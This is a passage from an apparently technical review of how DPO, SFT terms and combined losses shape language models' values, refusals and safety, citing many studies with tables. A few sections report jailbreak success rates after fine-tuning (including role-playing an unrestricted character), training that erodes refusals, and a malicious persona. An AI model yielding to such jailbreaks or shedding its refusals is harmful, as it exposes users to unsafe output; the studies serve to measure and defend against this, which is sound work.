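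This calculation leaves out the information in the responses themselves. The contrastive term trains the model on every token of both responses, and the SFT term trains it on every token of the chosen one. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.25, a 200-token response contains 400 bits, although most of them concern wording rather than values. The SFT term therefore extracts more information from each pair, which helps when pairs are scarce.

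But the SFT term makes wrong labels more harmful. If two annotators label the same pair in opposite ways, the two contrastive gradients cancel exactly at the start of training, which is reasonable when annotators disagree. The two SFT gradients instead add up to make both responses more likely. In the pair about the home address, a single wrong label would cause the SFT term to train the model to disclose the address.

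### Differences that nobody intended

The chosen and rejected responses usually differ in length and style as well as in the intended quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strongly such a side effect can mislead a model. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses with some feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share of rejected ones. If the feature appears independently in the two responses, someone who looks at nothing else can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

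½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

For example, suppose 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points. A rule could pick the response with bullet points, and pick at random when both or neither have them. It would be right in the 49% of pairs where only the chosen response has bullet points, and in half of the 42% where both or neither do. Its total accuracy would be 70%, even though it ignores the content of the answers. A model can lower its contrastive loss with the same shortcut.

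This formula does not include the number of pairs. If one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, every additional pair repeats the same difference in habits. Overall totals can also hide the shortcut. Suppose the first model uses headings in 80% of its mathematical answers and 20% of its code, and the second model does the reverse. With equal amounts of both subjects, headings are equally common in chosen and rejected responses overall, but within each subject, whether a response has headings correctly identifies it as chosen or rejected 80% of the time.

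Curci and colleagues counted how often the chosen response was the longer one:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen response longer |
|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by an AI judge | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87% |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 44% |

Formatting distinguishes the responses in the OLMo2 pairs, but length barely does. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as bold text and hash marks in answers to GSM8K problems. They tested it on responses from two pairs of models, including one OLMo2 pair. It scored 83% on one pair and 100% on the other, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

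An SFT term doesn't solve this problem, because the text it trains the model to imitate has the same length and formatting. It helps to include pairs in which the preferred response lacks the surface features that preferred responses usually have. In the home-address case, a curt refusal could be preferred to a long, courteous message that includes the address. The model may learn more about privacy from a few hundred such pairs than from many thousands in which the refusal is always more polite.

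### Responses outside the data

More labels on the same responses also do nothing for coverage. Raheja and Pochhi restate a theorem on how much coverage different methods need. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that a response appears in the data. Global coverage requires a finite number C such that, for every possible policy π,

average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over the policy's own responses ≤ C

If the data contain responses a, b and c with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, a policy that always answers c has a ratio of 1 / 0.1, so C must be at least 10. If c never appears, no finite C exists. According to the theorem, methods that train on fixed pairs, such as DPO, need global coverage to be sure of finding the best policy. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs only partial coverage, which means the condition has to hold only for the best policy.

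No realistic dataset can achieve global coverage with a small C. Long responses have such tiny probabilities that a policy that always gives one of them can push C above a billion. However, the theorem describes the worst case. Language models treat similar responses alike, so they also learn from a pair about responses that resemble the recorded ones. In practice, the theorem implies that collecting ten times as many pairs of the same kind hardly improves coverage.

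Fresh samples are a better remedy. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, a second round with new samples improved the score far more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round. Part of this remedy needs no labels. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and a KL penalty to the model's current output. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of that output under the current model and the reference model.

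The SFT term also eases the coverage requirement. It keeps probability on responses in the dataset, and the bound of Liu and colleagues requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained model is meant to match. But imitating the dataset cannot show which responses outside it are good.

Even unlimited labels would leave one problem, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Apart from the influence of the reference model, IPO ranks each response by its average win rate against the responses in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both alternatives, but the ranking depends on how often each response appears:

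| Share of A, B and C in the data | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 55.5% | 49.5% |

In the first row, B ranks first because it beats a weak response by a wide margin. Knowing all the preferences exactly would not change this. The problem does not arise if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but that is a doubtful assumption for values. Sampling mostly good responses, as in the second row, corrects the ranking, but the paper also proves that such sampling can concentrate the model on a few favoured responses.

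### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and pairs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, carried out more than 1,000 training runs to find out how to divide a limited number of examples between SFT and preference training. Each demonstration or preference pair counted as one example, and the totals ranged from 100 to 20,000. SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and preference training received the rest. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school mathematics. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, neither previously fine-tuned.

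Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone gave the best results with fewer than 1,000 examples. Above that, combining SFT examples with preference pairs did better, and the advantage grew as preference pairs took up more of the budget. How the budget was divided often mattered more than its size. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT. Their conclusion more cautiously recommends the mixture for budgets above 10,000 examples.

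When the whole budget went to preference pairs, with no SFT, small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

To see why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to GSM8K problems from each version of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model often gave a bare number without reasoning. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote out steps but rarely used the required format, and some answers repeated the same step until they reached the length limit. The average answer grew from 289 to 568 characters. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, answers averaged 446 characters, close to the 457 in the training data, and many more were correct.

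Part of this gain reflects format rather than mathematical ability. The rubric for the preference data gave 5 points to a correct solution in the exact format, 4 to a correct solution in a slightly different format, and 3 to a wrong solution in the right format. A model that had never seen the format would have had to learn it from comparisons. DPO makes this harder because it keeps the model close to the reference model. Lowering β, which weakens this constraint, improved the mathematics scores slightly.

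The costs per example also favour preference pairs:

| Annotator | Demonstration | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |

At $0.75 per human demonstration, the well-divided set of 5,000 would cost about $3,450 and the poorly divided set of 20,000 about $14,600. Training on 10,000 examples takes one hour and costs about $1.75, far less than human annotation. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other price ratios and found that, after some initial SFT, extra money should usually go to preference pairs unless demonstrations are much cheaper.

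However, these models went through SFT and DPO as separate stages, and the results may not carry over to a combined loss. When the SFT term targets the chosen response, every pair also serves as a demonstration, so the data budget doesn't have to be split between SFT and DPO. A combined loss might then work with fewer than 1,000 pairs, where DPO alone struggled. On the other hand, a combined loss on preference pairs uses the same prompts for both terms. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided reusing prompts across the two stages because it had given worse results in early experiments.

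If the findings do carry over, they suggest using a larger SFT weight for small datasets than for large ones. This is consistent with the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which α shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

### Subsets that beat the full dataset

Several studies have improved results by discarding preference pairs. In the most extreme case, a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on a small fraction of the pairs preserved refusals, while training on the full set reduced them.

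Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, looked for preference pairs with conflicting labels. UltraFeedback rates each response overall and on several aspects, and in nearly 30% of the samples the aspect ratings disagreed with the overall preference. For example, the preferred response might be more helpful but less truthful. The researchers trained a small reward model for each aspect, correcting for its bias towards long answers, and kept the pairs where the aspect scores most strongly supported the overall preference. DPO on the 30% of the data selected this way gave better results than DPO on all of it.

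This filter is a drawback for value alignment because it tends to remove pairs in which honesty conflicts with kindness, and those may be the pairs that show which value people put first.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the value of each pair for a particular model. A pair's influence is high if the update it causes points in the same direction as the average update from a separate validation set. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third separately:

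- On the third with the lowest influence, the loss on held-out pairs rose, and the model began to rank them wrongly.
- On the middle third, the held-out loss fell steadily.
- On the third with the highest influence, the held-out loss fell at first and then rose. The margins of a few pairs became very large while those of many others shrank.

The most valuable pairs were those with moderate influence. These pairs differed between models, and some that helped one model harmed another. Whether a dataset is clean or noisy therefore depends on the model, and a published subset may not suit a different one.

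Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers replaced influence with two quantities that took about five minutes in total to compute. One is the pair's reward margin, and the other is how much lower its loss is under a second model trained on the validation pairs. By selecting pairs using both quantities, they used 50% to 64% of the data and raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on the full set.

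Both methods start from a complete set of labelled pairs, so they reduce training time but not annotation. The discarded pairs may also have helped indirectly, for example as training data for the reward models. These studies show that many pairs in standard datasets are useless or harmful, but someone who collected only a third as many might not do as well.

A model may not need all of each response either. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every pair after a fixed share of their tokens and trained reward models on what was left. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better response:

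| Share of each response kept | Skywork dataset | RLHFlow dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
| 33% | | 62.44% |
| 25% | 69.92% | |

Models trained with DPO on shortened responses also did about as well as those trained on full ones, or better. Qi and colleagues don't recommend shortening responses as a way to align models, because it may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value. For example, a response can open politely and disclose a home address in its last sentence, and cutting it in half would remove the only difference that matters between it and the preferred response.

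### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues propose that a preference pair is useful because of the difference in quality between its two responses, which they call the delta, and that the chosen response need not be good in itself. They first removed from UltraFeedback every response that came from a model as strong as the Llama 3 models they wanted to train. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

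An experiment with formatting shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three:

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to a different response with 3 | 6.1 |

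SFT moved the model towards the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and went far beyond both, until almost every word was a heading. The contrastive loss therefore gives the model a direction but doesn't limit how far it moves. In a combined loss, the SFT term could provide that limit, because it penalizes giving chosen responses a low probability, as a model that turns every word into a heading would.

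Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data without strong models. They kept the 271,000 prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a still smaller one. Nobody judged the individual pairs. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
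| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various strong models | 63.0 |

The best of these sets worked as well as data that had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation alone. GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of the pairs with the rule that the larger model's response is better, and relabelling the pairs with its judgements made little difference to the average. Since the rule needs no annotator, the model must have learned almost entirely from the texts. That each label carries little information is therefore a weaker reason to collect many pairs than it first appears.

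Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from different pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in rating between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compares four datasets and reports the largest gains from the one designed for clear contrast, in which an AI model had revised the responses.

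Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. All of these responses were far better than what the model being trained could write, and DPO made both the chosen and the rejected ones less likely. An SFT term would probably have helped, because the chosen responses were worth imitating. If the chosen responses came from a weak model, an SFT term could make the model worse, as the SFT results on UltraFeedback suggest. The method works best with a low or zero SFT weight α when the chosen responses are weak, and with a higher α when they are strong.

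Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between this direction and the correct one. Training the student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's moves it along the difference between the two teachers. It improves if

(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

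where a_c, a_r and a₀ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which correspond to accuracies of 67%, 60% and 80%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself as long as the overlap is below 0.09. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. But real language models learn from similar text and may share many errors.

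The Olmo 3 developers used delta learning for their preference data, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses had made Olmo 3 worse. DPO on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

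### One contrast repeated many times

Curci and colleagues could not reproduce the success of delta learning. They took the preference data of OLMo2-1B, for which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. They trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each. OLMo2-1B improved by an average of 4.8 percentage points across four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost an average of 0.14 points when trained on data from single pairs of models. The six other models they tested also did worse with data from a single pair of models, although the larger model's responses were better.

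During training, the models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately on the single-pair data. The task was easier, but they learned less that was useful, as one would expect if they relied on length and formatting. Curci and colleagues did not remove those features and retrain the models, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

To test whether more variety helps, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one, still without using a judge. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but Mistral 7B did not benefit. Results for all four models remained well below those with judged data.

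These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of the judged data on OLMo-2-7B using a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models. The two groups trained different models on responses from different generators, and Curci and colleagues also used a different version of the DPO loss, averaged over tokens. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the disagreement. Delta learning can work with a single pair of models, but its success seems to depend on what else differs between the two.

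### Number, contrast or coverage

The evidence suggests that fewer than 10,000 preference pairs can be enough. Liu and colleagues roughly doubled a model's AlpacaEval 2 score with about 7,000 pairs, and Razin and colleagues raised refusals with a small fraction of an already small dataset. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations seem to be more useful than preference pairs, although that threshold comes from running supervised fine-tuning and preference training as separate stages and could be lower for a combined loss.

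Once there are a few thousand preference pairs, how the chosen and rejected responses differ matters more than the number of pairs. The chosen response has to be better in the intended respect, and the two responses must not also differ in the same unintended way in every pair. Large datasets often meet this condition by accident because they mix many prompts, authors and styles. Someone who varies these deliberately can probably use fewer pairs, but a dataset that repeats the same unintended difference will mislead the model however large it is.

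When the goal is a broad set of values, the strongest argument for a large dataset is coverage. A model cannot learn how to discuss euthanasia or immigration from a few hundred pairs about home addresses, even with an SFT term on the same responses. But coverage depends on how many kinds of situation and response the pairs include. Another 10,000 comparisons between refusing and disclosing an address would add almost nothing, while a few comparisons with a response that names only the street would cover a case the model has never seen.

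## What the combination does to a model's values

Training on a dataset that covers immigration and euthanasia can leave a model's stances on them unchanged. Whether they change depends on whether the model learns its stances by imitating good responses or by comparing good responses with worse ones. Bhatia and colleagues investigated this in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, measuring each model's stances repeatedly during SFT and then during preference training.

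Their 550 questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values written by people in 75 countries. The researchers grouped the prompts by topic, kept 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, and sampled 50 questions from each. GPT-4o assigns each of the model's answers a probability of support, neutrality and opposition. The drift on a topic is the change in the average probability of each stance between two points in training. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

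### Early shifts during SFT

The SFT stage used either WildChat, which has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which has about 47,000 synthetic examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38, and this probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral stance and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

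These shifts match the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. A model that imitates these neutral examples can appear to hold more moderate values when it has mostly learned to avoid answering.

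### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, and report that stances changed little. This fits DPO, which on UltraFeedback changed no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. However, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both larger shifts than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

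The researchers attribute the generally small changes to a low value gap. They measure the gap in a pair as the distance between the stances of its two responses:

value gap = √[(s_w − s_l)² + (n_w − n_l)² + (o_w − o_l)²]

where s, n and o are the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose. If the chosen response scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rejected one 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is 0.14. The largest possible gap, between full support and full opposition, is 1.41. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

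The preferred and rejected responses in a pair can differ greatly on one topic and not at all on another, and a model cannot learn a stance from a contrastive loss if both responses share it.

### Pairs with opposed stances

To widen the gap, Bhatia and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answer 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a position and once against it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the chosen response, and in the other the opposing answer was. The table shows how much the chosen stance gained on average over the 11 topics, calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix:

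| Model after SFT | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B or Qwen3 4B, Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B or Qwen3 4B, Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

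The appendix lists identical drifts for the two models trained on Alpaca, probably because of a copying error, so the last two rows could belong to either model.

When the chosen and rejected answers express widely different values, DPO can move a model's stances as far as SFT does. PPO barely moved the WildChat models, but it moved the Alpaca model further than DPO did when the opposing answers were chosen. Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT therefore doesn't hold for every starting model.

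They also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already leans towards and shifts the model only partway towards one it does not lean towards. The Qwen model fits this, but the Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. On abortion, the Llama model's probability of opposition rose by 0.90, an almost complete reversal.

They attribute this to DPO's gradient being strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high probability. However, the weight σ(−m) starts at 0.5 for every pair, whatever the reference probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the same change in odds raises the probability of an unlikely stance by less. Multiplying the odds by 13.5 raises a stance from 40% to 90%, but raises one at 5% only to 42%.

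Another problem with comparing the algorithms is that DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of SimPO and PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's small drifts to its target margin γ, because training slows once the chosen response leads the rejected one by γ. A larger γ should then have produced larger drifts, but changing γ made little difference. They do not report a test with equal learning rates.

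Two details in the paper need correcting or at least checking. On immigration, the main text reports that support rose by 0.46 in the oppose condition, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. The text also describes a smaller β as keeping a DPO model closer to its reference. This is the opposite of the usual reading, found, for example, in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), and it conflicts with the paper's own account of PPO. Bhatia and colleagues report that their tests with different β values confirmed the statement about DPO, so it may not be a slip. The main DPO runs all used a β of 0.1, so their results don't depend on which reading is right.

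### Safety in Olmo 3 and Gemini

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) measured the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct across its training. Safety-related values grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse.

Sun and colleagues partly predicted this change from the preference data, without training a model. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, and compared the result with directions that represent particular values. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, although the method may mostly have detected the difference in refusals.

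The result may depend on off-policy data, since other models wrote many of the responses in Olmo's preference dataset. DPO might have preserved refusals better with responses close to Olmo's own. But refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained models on the models' own samples, so on-policy data don't guarantee that refusals will be preserved. How the chosen response compares with the model's usual answer also matters. If a safety-trained model would refuse a request, a chosen response that gives a mild warning and then helps may be safer than the rejected one and still teach the model to comply. An SFT term would make this worse by training the model to imitate that response.

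Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been through pretraining and SFT. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task. Automated raters also looked for problem behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models had very similar results, which the researchers had not expected. They caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

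One commenter on the post suggested that Google's safety training in the later stages may be weak, in which case the result is weak evidence of what such training can do. Another asked how the models performed after pretraining alone. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much SFT contributed, and Google DeepMind itself credits the combination of pretraining and SFT. A third asked what counted as SFT, since the same loss can also train a model on responses that another version of the model wrote under special instructions.

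### What sequential training implies for a combined loss

In all three studies, SFT came before preference training, so the results cannot be used to fully separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of the order. A base model has no settled way of answering questions, so whichever method comes first may have an unusually large influence.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* gives better evidence because it also tests SFT as the last stage. The study used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. It used SFT to train 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different shares of Democratic answers, from none to all, and then trained each version again with either SFT or DPO. A second round of SFT could bring every version to equal agreement with the two parties, using data with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. After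 DPO on evenly mixed data, the models stayed close to their earlier leanings, and reversing a strong leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers. As the last stage, SFT therefore shifted these models more easily than DPO did.

The SFT term in a combined loss may not affect a model's values as strongly as a separate SFT stage does. In a separate stage, the gradient comes entirely from SFT, while at most published settings the SFT term in a combined loss starts out 10 to 100 times weaker than the contrastive one. The training texts also differ, since Bhatia and colleagues used general instruction data for SFT, whereas the term in a combined loss usually imitates the chosen responses.

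The SFT term could still change a model's values on standard datasets where DPO alone does not. Suppose 70% of the chosen responses about immigration support it, as do 70% of the rejected ones, while the model supports it in 40% of its answers. Because support is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, the contrastive term does not consistently push the model towards it. The SFT term pushes the model towards 70%, and a weak push can add up over many pairs if nothing opposes it. If the chosen responses are the model's own samples, they already express roughly its own stances, so the SFT term should help to preserve them. None of these studies tested this.

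The chosen responses may shift a model's values even if they don't discuss values. In another experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, models with different political, educational or religious leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K. Smaller models trained to imitate these answers moved towards the leanings of the model that wrote them. Applying an SFT term to another model's mathematical solutions might therefore transfer some of that model's values.

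When a later training stage reverses a model's stance, the new stance may also be easier to undo. After a second stage had turned a Republican-leaning model into a Democratic-leaning one, scaling down that stage's weight changes switched 59% of the answers that matched the Democratic majority back to the Republican majority's answer. When both stages had favoured Republican answers, scaling down the second stage's changes switched none of the answers that matched the Republican majority to the Democratic one. Measuring which party a model agrees with at the end of training doesn't show this difference.

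### Training on one value at a time

Either the preference loss or supervised fine-tuning can move a model towards a value when the data are selected for that value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They searched six existing preference datasets for pairs in which one response clearly expressed a value better than the other. They found enough pairs to build a separate set of 4,000 for each of 49 values. Most other pairs in such datasets train the model on something else.

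Researchers trained four base models on individual values, using DPO in one set of runs and SFT on synthetic examples in another. Both methods consistently moved the models towards the target value, but training on one value also changed others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activations predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45.

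Neither signal is stronger for every value. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares SFT and DPO under matched settings on four values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values:

| Target value | Average gain with SFT | Average gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| Power | −0.011 | 0.093 |
| Security | −0.118 | −0.148 |
| Stimulation | 0.253 | 0.081 |

Both methods moved the model in the wrong direction on security. The SFT figure for hedonism comes from only one saved version of the model, so the small difference there means little.

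The contrastive signal can also help limit side effects on other values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes a DPO dataset designed to weaken one value, in which the chosen response opposes that value. For all other values, the chosen response is still the affirming one, to discourage the model from abandoning them too. An SFT term on the chosen responses would support both weakening the target value and preserving the others.

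### Six objectives on harmless tasks

Fine-tuning on an ordinary task such as arithmetic can weaken a model's safety training, and the choice of loss may affect how much. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Four were SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty. The fifth marked training examples with control tokens for safe and unsafe behaviour. The sixth, inoculation prompting, added explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model would associate such behaviour with the request.

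The researchers then tried to get harmful answers out of the models with five kinds of jailbreak, such as asking the model to play an unrestricted character. The methods differed little after small amounts of training. With more training on GSM8K, vulnerability grew fastest under SFT and DPO and slowest under ORPO. After 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO model 8.7% of the time, but that model solved only 60.0% of the problems. The model trained with inoculation prompting had a similar jailbreak rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

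ORPO's advantage was limited to GSM8K. The table shows average jailbreak success rates in percent across all amounts of training, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | GSM8K | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |

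Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed with statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. With long training on GSM8K, agreement rose under DPO and rose most under SFT. It did not measurably change under ORPO or under SFT with a KL penalty. The researchers hypothesize that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model while its contrastive term separates safe from unsafe answers.

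As the paper defines them, DPO and ORPO differ from the standard methods with those names. Its DPO has no reference model, and its ORPO compares log-probabilities instead of odds. Its DPO therefore resembles CPO without the SFT term, and its ORPO resembles CPO with it, which makes the comparison between them more relevant to combined losses in general. If the listed contrastive weight of 0.05 applies to the formula as written, the SFT push on the chosen response is at least 20 times as strong as the contrastive push, so this ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected response.

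The comparison with SFT is less fair because the preference data included unsafe rejected responses, which plain SFT never used. ORPO may have been safer than SFT because it trained on these examples of what to avoid. That doesn't explain its advantage over DPO, which trained on the same kind of pairs.

### Combined losses on value-laden pairs

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) used a combined loss to train a language model on political disagreement. Their data came from about 100,000 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates had written for a voting advice website. Each prompt names a party, a language and a political question. The chosen response is a comment by a candidate of that party, and the rejected one is a comment on the same question by a candidate of another party.

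This design avoids much of the confusion between values and style. Candidates wrote both responses, and a comment chosen for one party can be rejected for another, so a model can't reduce the loss by always favouring longer or more polite answers. Some pairs differ little in values, however, because candidates of different parties sometimes agree.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with ORPO and compared it with the same model after SFT alone. They measured how closely the generated comments resembled real ones with MAUVE, a score on which higher is better:

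| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

Human annotators preferred the ORPO model's comments in about 60% of comparisons. The rate was also about 60% when their choice depended on accuracy, but only 44% when it depended on nuance. The contrastive term may have sharpened the differences between parties but made the comments somewhat less nuanced.

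Stammbach and colleagues did not tune the settings of either method, and their brief attempts with DPO produced unsatisfactory text, so the study lacks a proper comparison with a purely contrastive loss. It also shows only that the model learned to express a party's position when the prompt asks for it, not what stance the model takes when no party is named.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to change the default character of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, caring and malicious ones. A larger model wrote the chosen responses while following about ten statements describing the persona, and the model in training wrote the rejected responses without those statements. The loss combined DPO with a KL penalty and an SFT term on the chosen responses, with α and β both set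 to 0.1. The models then went through further SFT on 12,000 texts in which they described themselves or talked to another copy of themselves.

The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had a judge model identify the trait from the answer. They used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to calculate how strongly the model favoured each one. Models trained for a persona focused on human flourishing became less arrogant and placed more weight on ethics, while those trained for the malicious persona became more argumentative and less remorseful. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the same persona.

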